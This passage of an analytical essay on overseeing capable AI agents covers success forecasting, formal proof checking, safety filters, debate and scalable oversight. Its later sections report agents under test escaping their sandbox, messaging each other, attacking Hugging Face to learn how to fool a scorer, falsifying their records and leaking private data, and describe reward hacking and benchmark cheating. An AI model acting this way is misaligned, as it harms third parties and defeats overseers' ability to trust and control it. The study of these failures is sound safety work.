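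The test of ADeLe covered 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The main measure of accuracy, AUROC, is the chance that the forecaster gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Averaged over the models, with more weight on the stronger ones, ADeLe scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Its probabilities were also close to actual success rates, with an average gap of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

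The preprint by Zhou and colleagues gives scores for each model, including these:

| Language model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 0.785 | 0.733 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.811 | 0.795 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.853 | 0.811 |

(Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88 per cent accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and the largest Llama model. This appears to restate their AUROC on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of forecasts that were correct.)

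The forecaster's score on familiar tasks rose with every increase in model size, both among the five Llama models and among four reasoning models from DeepSeek. These results are evidence against a general trade-off between capability and the predictability of success.

OpenAI's o1 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o, but its failures were harder to predict. On entirely new benchmarks, the forecaster's score fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models such as o1, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. This could mean that models trained to reason at length are less predictable. Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that the tests contained too few extremely difficult questions, which left the forecaster with few failures to learn from.

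AUROC also hides how a model's overall success rate affects its predictability, which matters to an overseer. If a forecaster knew only how often each model succeeds and used that rate as the forecast for every question, the average surprise would be 0.48 bits for Babbage-002, an old model that answers 10 per cent of questions correctly, 0.98 bits for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.63 bits for o1. An almost perfect model would be as predictable as one that nearly always fails. On a fixed set of questions, growing capability can therefore make success harder to forecast at first and easier later.

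### Forecasting actions

Like other assessors, ADeLe predicts whether a model will succeed rather than what it will do. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that only a modest number of their questions require a model to interact with its surroundings or adapt its decisions. The grandmasters came closer to predicting actions, but they chose one move at a time and all faced the same program.

None of these experiments tests Vingean uncertainty directly. A direct test would require several versions of an agent, from weak to strong, and forecasters who had the same information and time for each one. Before each run, the forecasters would write down probabilities for the agent's next actions and for the result. If Vingean uncertainty grows with capability, their surprise at the actions should rise as the agent gets stronger, while their surprise at the result falls.

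The experimenters would also need to run each agent repeatedly from the same starting point to measure how much its actions vary. Suppose the forecasters' average surprise at an agent's next action rises from two bits to three. If the agent's own variation accounts for one bit both times, the part due to the forecasters' ignorance has doubled from one bit to two, and lessons like those the grandmasters received might reduce it. If the agent's variation has instead risen from one bit to two, lessons cannot remove the extra bit.

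Observers might also be less surprised by an agent's actions as it becomes more capable. A weak chess player chooses among many moves that look reasonable to him, whereas a very strong one may find the single best move every time. The stronger player's moves would then vary less, and anyone able to find the best move could predict them more easily. This would be easy to test in chess, since programs of every strength already exist and can replay any position. The results might not carry over to tasks such as repairing software or flying an aircraft, where several quite different courses of action may work equally well.

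## Guarantees on results that do not rest on predicting the steps

An assessor that gives a car a 97 per cent chance of arriving safely bases that figure on past performance. The figure may become wrong if the car's software changes or an adversary starts looking for cases in which the car fails. An outcome-level guarantee instead covers everything the agent could do within stated limits, however unusual.

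### What a guarantee has to state

Let E be the class of environments that the guarantee covers. For each environment e in E, let A(e) be the set of permitted action sequences, and let r(e, a) be the result when the agent takes the sequence a. If φ is the specified property, the guarantee is

for every e in E and every a in A(e): φ(r(e, a)) is true

When chance affects the result, nobody may be able to promise this much. The guarantee then limits the probability of failure to a stated bound δ:

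for every e in E and every a in A(e): P[φ(r(e, a)) is false] ≤ δ

If the agent reacts to what it observes, a stands for a policy instead of a fixed list of actions. Neither formula includes a prediction of which a the agent will choose. The coin toss between the northern and southern routes gave the commander a similar guarantee about her average success, wherever the enemy put his missiles.

A guarantee for "every e in E" is hard to provide because it has to hold even in the worst environment. Suppose a car always crashes on one road in a hundred and never on the others. A driver who picks a road at random has a 1 per cent chance of crashing, but an enemy who knows the bad road will send the car there every time. To prevent that crash, the designer has to either fix the car's behaviour on the bad road or remove the road from E, in which case somebody has to keep the car off it.

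The guarantee holds for every a in A(e), including sequences that result from the agent's mistakes, random choices or deliberate attempts to break the property, so the overseer doesn't need to know the agent's motives. However, the designer must forbid every sequence that could break the property, including some that a competent agent would have used well. The agent must also be physically unable to act outside A(e). A guarantee that covered only moves on the board would not have applied to the noughts-and-crosses program that turned its transistors into a radio.

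A bound δ above zero makes a guarantee easier to obtain, but the risk accumulates over repeated runs. If each run fails independently with a probability of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is about 63 per cent. If δ comes from an estimate rather than a known source of chance, such as a die, the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate.

### Checking an answer without finding it

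Suppose someone asks an agent for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A person with no shortcut would try dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn, and would succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. If the agent answers 83 and 97, one multiplication shows that it is right. The agent may have tried the primes in order, guessed, or noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7² and therefore (90 − 7)(90 + 7). The person checking doesn't need to know which method it used, because a wrong pair would fail the multiplication however capable the agent was.

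The difference in work between finding a number's factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of work by one processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Most computer scientists believe that finding such proofs is sometimes far harder than checking them, though nobody has proved it.

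Many results come with no easily checked proof. If a chess program evaluates a queen sacrifice as winning, a person checking this may have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. An agent's report that it found no security flaw in a program likewise includes nothing its overseer can quickly check.

### How a proof assistant accepts an unforeseen proof

Checking has gone furthest in mathematics. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, someone writes a theorem as a formal statement and then supplies a proof, both as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. In terms of the formula, A(e) contains every text that an agent could submit, and the guaranteed property is that any statement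 the kernel accepts follows from the axioms. This assumes that the kernel has no bugs and the computer works properly. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the kernel checks one finished proof and doesn't have to decide what every program would do.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, showed how this works when nobody has planned the agent's steps. In 2024, it and a companion system for geometry reached the silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) treats this result as an early point in a period of rapid progress. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Its overseers didn't have to foresee its arguments, because Lean's kernel could reject any invalid proof. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so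 they had decided what AlphaProof had to prove before it started.

AI-written proofs can look unlike human ones and still pass Lean's kernel, which checks only whether a proof is valid. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, Lean's main library. The mix of steps in OpenAI's proofs was 5.8 times as far from mathlib's as random samples of mathlib were from the rest of it. Much of this difference came from automated routines, but the ratio was still between 3.4 and 3.9 after Aryal collapsed their output. The comparison doesn't control for subject, so some of the remaining difference may reflect what the theorems were about. Aryal also found that 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs were longer than they would have been without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 per cent in mathlib.

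### Why people still have to read the statement

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a project on statistical learning. The theorem concerned a series of random changes, each of which should average zero given everything known beforehand. An early version of the Lean code also required each change to be known beforehand. Only a change of exactly zero meets both conditions, so the theorem was true but did not apply to anything that varied. A developer later repaired the statement in an update whose title begins "Fix vacuity".

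Such mistakes are fairly common even in careful work. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that turned 20 research papers on optimisation into Lean projects, all of which compiled without gaps. Reviewers judged 473 of the 494 declarations faithful to the papers, but the kernel had accepted the other 21 as well. Human translators make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated the main results of 50 papers by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then audited the files and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the audit found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that its theorem needed to be true.

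AI models can therefore help with the reading, but they are not yet good enough to do it alone. Qiu and colleagues asked six models whether an informal claim matched its Lean code in each of 197 pairs. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7 per cent of the time. Answering "no match" every time would have scored 55.8 per cent. Another OpenAI model supplied most of the reference answers, and a person decided the uncertain cases, so the score partly measures agreement between two related models.

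A formal proof can also assume the hardest steps instead of proving them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Park recounts that one attempt to formalise the disproof filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholder structures, which passed the type checker but proved nothing. Another team finished a formalisation, but took the two deepest results it needed as unproven hypotheses. The assumptions are visible in the second version because they appear in the theorem's statement. It guarantees that the disproof works if those two results are true.

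### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results in a 249-page document. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its model wrote a Lean certificate for each result. A much larger release on 6 October was only partly checked in this way. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model that had been given about 4,000 problems.

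About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean formalisation, a figure that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave at the end of November. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not. For those 216, readers depend on ordinary arguments that were written by a machine and are largely unreviewed. OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

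Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The kernel would have rejected any formal proof that relied on the wrong sign, but it would not have detected a missing citation or a hypothesis that made the theorem weaker than its title.

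Having Lean files also does not guarantee that a result is among the 42 per cent. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, lists one family in which only four of nine manuscripts have Lean files, and these cover "engineering lemmas". Qiu and colleagues found a manuscript whose theorem requires a two-dimensional object but whose formalisation omits that requirement. OpenAI discloses the omission in its documentation, so readers can find it by checking the stated scope, but not by checking only that the code compiles.

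A written argument needs its own check, separate from the check on its formal version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced code that compiled. Anyone who took the code as a check on the original argument would have approved a wrong proof.

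Something similar, though less serious, happened with OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion, which came with Lean code in September. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four more derivatives than the answer has, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the code does solve the problem, the theorem has a guarantee that the paper lacks, which matters to anyone who wants to build on the paper's lemmas.

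Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. A mathematician can still compare a particular statement with its translation, and this is worth doing slowly for a famous problem. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and described this as part of another prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, replies that the official problem expressly excludes "weak existence", the kind that the released Lean code establishes. If so, the code may correctly prove a different statement from the one in the prize problem.

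### Safety filters

An overseer can reject a bad proof without harm, because nothing happens while the kernel checks it. A car keeps moving even when a command is rejected, so a safety filter checks each of the agent's commands before it takes effect and replaces any that would leave the car without a safe way to stop.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and they then slow it by 5 m/s every second. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before the brakes respond and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres. In general, a car at speed v with delay τ and braking b needs a clear distance d of at least

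vτ + v²/(2b)

The filter uses this formula in a short cycle, perhaps ten times a second:

1. The agent proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The filter calculates where the car will be, and how fast it will be going, at the end of the next tenth of a second if it obeys.
3. It checks whether the car could still stop in time from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the filter brakes.

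Suppose a lorry has stopped 52 metres ahead of the car. If the agent proposes to hold its speed, the car will be 50 metres from the lorry at the next check, which is just enough room to stop, so the filter allows it. If the agent proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car will be slightly closer and moving at 20.3 m/s, and it would need more than 51 metres to stop. The filter refuses and brakes, and the car stops two metres short of the lorry. If the agent instead proposes to swing into an empty lane, the filter will permit this too, whatever the agent's reason, as long as a safe stop remains available there.

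The filter checks each command as the agent proposes it, based on what the car's brakes can do, and never forecasts what the agent will propose next. The proof that the car never hits the lorry works by induction. The car starts with a safe stop available. The filter permits only commands that preserve a safe stop, and if a proposed command would not, it uses the stop still available. The proof holds whether the agent is brilliant, random or malicious.

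It does rest on a physical model, in which the car is a point that moves in a straight line, holds its speed for half a second and then slows at a constant 5 m/s² towards a stationary obstacle. The model also assumes that the sensors measure distance and speed exactly. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car would need about 77 metres to stop. If the filter still allowed only 50 metres, the car could hit the lorry at 12.6 m/s, or about 45 km/h. A cautious designer could widen E to include rain by assuming a wet road all year, but the car would then keep an extra 27 metres from everything in front of it even on dry days.

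Engineers have several versions of this idea. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) describes a "shield" computed from a simplified model of the environment and a formal safety rule. The shield either offers the agent only safe actions or corrects its unsafe choices. In runtime assurance, a simple, verified controller can take over from a complex, unverified one. F-16s have carried a system of this type since 2014. It intervenes only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls it upright and pulls up.

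The F-16 needs that manoeuvre because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Every filter depends on a fallback that is safe from wherever the agent might be, and some jobs may not have one. A surgical robot halfway through an operation can't simply do nothing. An opponent can also exploit a fallback. Anyone who knows that the car always brakes for people can hold it up by standing in the road, because the filter guarantees that the car won't hit them but doesn't guarantee that it will reach its destination.

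### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to extend this kind of assurance from brakes to AI systems. The approach requires three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification in that model. In the braking example, the equations of motion are the world model, "never touch the lorry" is the specification, and the verifier is whatever checks the induction. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a certainty.

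The most common criticism is that a proof about a model applies only to the model, which may not match the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes this argument. A braking model needs only a handful of numbers, but a model that could show a new drug to be harmless would need an account of human biology that nobody has and measurements of the patient that nobody could take. The harms people fear most from advanced AI, such as new pathogens or mass manipulation, involve biology and psychology that are similarly hard to model. On this view, formal methods will remain useful for software and simple machines but will not work for the cases that motivated the proposal.

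Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it represents its uncertainty accurately. It can include a range of braking strengths, or several rival theories, and the proof must hold for all of them. The system can also use sensors to compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a fallback when the two diverge. This works well when the uncertainty has known limits, as it does with tyres. It helps much less when every theory in the set omits a harmful mechanism, because the sensors may detect the mismatch only after the harm, and a set wide enough to include the mechanism may rule out every useful action.

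Critics also doubt that anyone could verify a neural network with billions of parameters. Nobody has to analyse the network if the agent must supply a proof that its plan is safe, or if a verified filter stands between the network and the world. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, so a more capable agent could produce better proofs while the checker stayed small. People must still specify what counts as harm, which is hard when it includes more than physical contact with a lorry.

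In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple, to test this approach. The plan was for advanced AI to help experts build the world models and proofs, and to use the result as a "gatekeeper" for AI in specific applications, such as running an electricity grid. Focusing on single applications seems right, since engineers already have usable equations for a grid and regulators state what must not happen to it.

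### Guaranteeing a rate of harm

An overseer without a good model can still limit how often harm occurs, if she finds out about each case afterwards. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a method that chooses among several actions proposed by a strong agent, one of which is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. A panel of weaker models scores each action. The penalty for an action, Δ, is the sum of the differences between its scores and the baseline's, and the method picks the action with the highest value of

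U − λΔ

U is how useful the agent rates the action, and λ is the level of caution. After each action, λ changes according to whether harm followed:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, α is the rate of harm the overseer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so nineteen harmless actions offset a harmful one. If harm kept occurring more often than one time in twenty, λ would keep rising.

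It can't, because of a condition that Overman and Bayati call being "eventually safe": cautious enough settings must remove the harm. Once λ passes some level λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the method always picks the baseline, which by assumption does no harm. This gives a bound on the average harm over the first n actions, where λ₀ is the starting level:

average harm ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / n

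For example, if λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 3, the guaranteed upper bound is about 8.7 per cent after 300 actions and approaches 5 per cent as n grows. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, on average, Sonnet was secretly instructed to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was called ten times to review each patch alongside four randomly chosen files.

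| Method | Flawed patches deployed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but it is less clear how much the reviewers contributed. An overseer who ignored them, deployed the thorough patch in a random 9 per cent of cases and used the minimal patch in the rest could expect about 5 per cent of her patches to be flawed. She could also expect to solve 13.5 per cent of the problems, only two or three problems fewer than the method solved. However, she would need to know beforehand how often the thorough patch is flawed, whereas the method adjusts as it goes. The harmless baseline and the feedback guarantee the rate of harm, and better reviewers would make the agent more useful at that rate. In a second test,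 on a text adventure game, a 15 per cent target cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent without reducing reward, possibly because ethical behaviour was often rewarded in that game.

The experimenters had planted the flaws, so they knew at once which patches were bad. Real flaws can stay hidden for years. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds when feedback has limited delays and some random error, but they say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It adds caution only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the first failure is catastrophic.

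### Debate over results the overseer cannot check

An overseer working alone often can't tell a good result from a bad one, even afterwards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that a second AI system could help. The two systems defend different answers to a question, taking turns to make short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. Because only one can win, each has a reason to point out the other's errors.

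Checking every line of play to see whether the queen sacrifice forces checkmate within the next ten turns would mean examining about 10¹³ lines, assuming 20 choices at each turn. In a debate, the system that doubts the sacrifice gives what it thinks is the best reply, the other system answers, and they continue until the ten turns are over. The judge looks at only that line and needs only to recognise checkmate. The defender has a good answer to every reply if the sacrifice is sound; otherwise, the doubter has a reply that refutes it.

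Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe the gain from debate. A judge who has a reasonable amount of time and reads a proof from one adviser can settle questions in NP. If she instead listens to two debaters who play perfectly, she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger. In a small experiment, a neural network judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 88.9 per cent of the time when debaters chose the pixels, compared with 59.4 per cent without a debate.

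The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take more computing power than anyone will ever have, and that the judge gets the last, small question right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras weakened the first assumption with "doubly-efficient" debate. In their version, an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent who has exponentially more, if the debater can lay out its reasoning as steps that a judge could check one at a time.

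A dishonest debater can exploit arguments that split a claim into smaller claims by dividing a false claim into 1,000 plausible steps. At least one step is wrong, but even the dishonest debater doesn't know which. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step, and a judge who inspects one step at random will probably approve it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

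*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a way round this problem. One system, the prover, splits the claim into steps. Another, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then challenge one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that step. In a simplified example, if the estimator gives each of 1,000 independent steps a probability of 99.9 per cent, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being right. To defend the argument, the prover must show that a particular estimate is too low, which is hard if it doesn't know where the error is.

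Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can now win using about as much computation as the opponent. The main assumption, stability, is that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The 1,000-step argument is not stable, because raising the estimate for each step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent raises the estimate for the whole argument from 37 to 90 per cent. A true claim may therefore lose if the only argument for it is a long, fragile chain of reasoning. Mathematical proofs are often chains of this kind, but an overseer can check them with a proof assistant instead.

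These theorems describe debate between ideal players. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one in practice. It measures ability in Elo points, as chess does, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91 per cent. The researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to catch it, and fitted curves relating success in each game to general ability. They then calculated how well oversight would work in a chain where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, up to a total gap of 400 points.

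| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor planted in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Intermediate overseers help by keeping each gap small, but every link can fail. Four links that each hold 90 per cent of the time will all hold only 66 per cent of the time. The rates in the table come from curves fitted to particular games and models, so they could be quite different with better protocols or trained judges. The rates fall further as the gap widens, and even the rate for debate is far from the small δ an overseer would want before relying on a guarantee.

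## Where a guarantee on results is not enough

A safety filter can stop a car short of a lorry without predicting how the agent will drive. Someone might generalise from this and argue that an overseer with good assurance about an agent's results never needs to foresee its steps. The argument rests on five premises:

1. People can state in advance what matters about the result.
2. The means matter only through the result.
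3. A bad result shows in time for someone to correct it.
4. An agent's competence carries over to opponents who look for its weaknesses.
5. Results in tests forecast results in use.

An overseer with a proof that covers every permitted action in every relevant environment does not need the premises about opponents and tests, because the proof already accounts for both. She still needs to have proved the right property. Most overseers have only a record of past successes, so they need all five premises.

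### Meeting the measure and missing the purpose

About a decade ago, an agent learned to play a boat-racing game that rewarded it for hitting targets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that it hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Suppose each target is worth 10 points, finishing is worth 200, and the boat can reach a target every two seconds. Circling for a minute then earns 300 points. A more skilful agent would circle faster and score higher, still without finishing. A forecast of a high score would have been correct even though the boat didn't complete the race.

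The designer can easily correct this mistake once she has watched the boat, for example by rewarding only the finish. In narrow jobs such as winning at chess, the corrected measure may cover everything she wants. But she needed a failure to learn what to specify, which is acceptable only if failures are visible and do little harm.

OpenAI found another case in which a better measure of the product would not have been enough. An agent asked to recreate a software package exploited a flaw in its testing interface to access the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent had questioned whether this was allowed, then dismissed the concern. Testing what the software does cannot distinguish a copy from an honest reconstruction that works equally well. Comparing the submitted code with the original might expose a crude copy, but the fault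 lies in where the software came from, so the designer has to set rules for how the agent may produce it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target program through one specified weakness, and was told that any other approach would count as a failure. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access.

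Many of the tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed came from those 198. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

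Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. In fact, OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer. The agents would have got full marks by submitting the answers they could already produce, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

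This account of their motives is well supported but not certain. The investigators read the agents' unedited reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, but many of these were so long that they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them.

OpenAI had tested the barriers around the agents but did not foresee that the agents would combine previously unknown flaws to get past them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had wrong when she began investigating. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately, had not expected so much messaging, and had thought the agents were after the answers. She was also surprised that agents would risk failing their own tasks to help the group, and that they went to such lengths to falsify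 their own records. Under Vingean uncertainty, an observer can be fairly sure of a capable agent's result only if she knows its objective, and Cotra had guessed the objective wrongly even though she knew the result.

A defender of guarantees on results could answer that the damage to Hugging Face was also a result, and that OpenAI's specification should have covered it. This is correct if "the result" includes everything an agent changes. But then the overseer can't check the result just by looking at the answer. She has to watch everything the agent touches, which is most of the work that foresight of results was supposed to spare her. Some wrongs also change nothing she could inspect afterwards. For example, an agent might read a private file without changing it, which would be harmless only if the owner had given permission.

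### One model with three time horizons

A measurement can change enormously depending on whether it matters how the model gets its results, as METR (2026) found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol about two weeks before the attack. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR calculates this by setting the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

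GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses a method the task forbids, and in one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, which differ only in how it scored those runs:

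| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model can do work that takes a person nearly seven weeks if only the result matters, but less than a day and a half of office hours if the means matter too. The middle figure, which leaves out the cheating runs, is hardly a compromise, because excluding those runs removed all the data on several of the longest tasks.

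METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and the highest is far outside the range where it trusts its tasks. It used other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The first figure also depends on METR having detected the cheating, because any undetected cheating would count as an honest success.

### Harm that comes too late to correct

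An overseer can tolerate some bad results if she notices them quickly and can undo them. At OpenAI the signs came early, but nobody connected them. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the immediate fault, and the tests resumed because the people in charge of the repair did not know what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signs as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI did not link its own agents to the intrusion until 20 July.

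Delay matters more with agents than with people because agents act faster. An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 180 actions in half an hour and nearly 78,000 in nine days. OpenAI's remedy is to monitor the agents' reasoning as they work. After the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible but generous, since OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight.

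Some harm can't be undone even if it is detected promptly. During the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The company can delete such a dataset, but not any copies that strangers have downloaded. The commander is in a worse position because she can't undo a missile strike on the wrong ship. Backups and a delay before actions take effect can make many software mistakes reversible, but somebody has to decide beforehand which actions need them.

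Other harm stays hidden because it first looks like success. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training then reinforced them. Each rewarded cheat would have appeared in the results as a completed task. The harm may have come weeks later, when the model used similar methods in hacking tests, although OpenAI says only that the training may have contributed.

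Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, conclude that people have to assess an agent's actions as it takes them, because its mistakes can be damaging or irreversible and reviewing its output does not reliably catch them. They also warn that long use of automated systems weakens the attention and skill this supervision requires. An overseer who plans to correct bad results as they appear may therefore become worse at recognising them.

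### Superhuman players that lose to weak ones

The commander would like to infer from her aircraft's long record of victories that it will win tomorrow. The Go program KataGo had a far better record than any aircraft. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose to attack it because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

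Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When planning ahead, it could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's moves. Trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect until it was too late.

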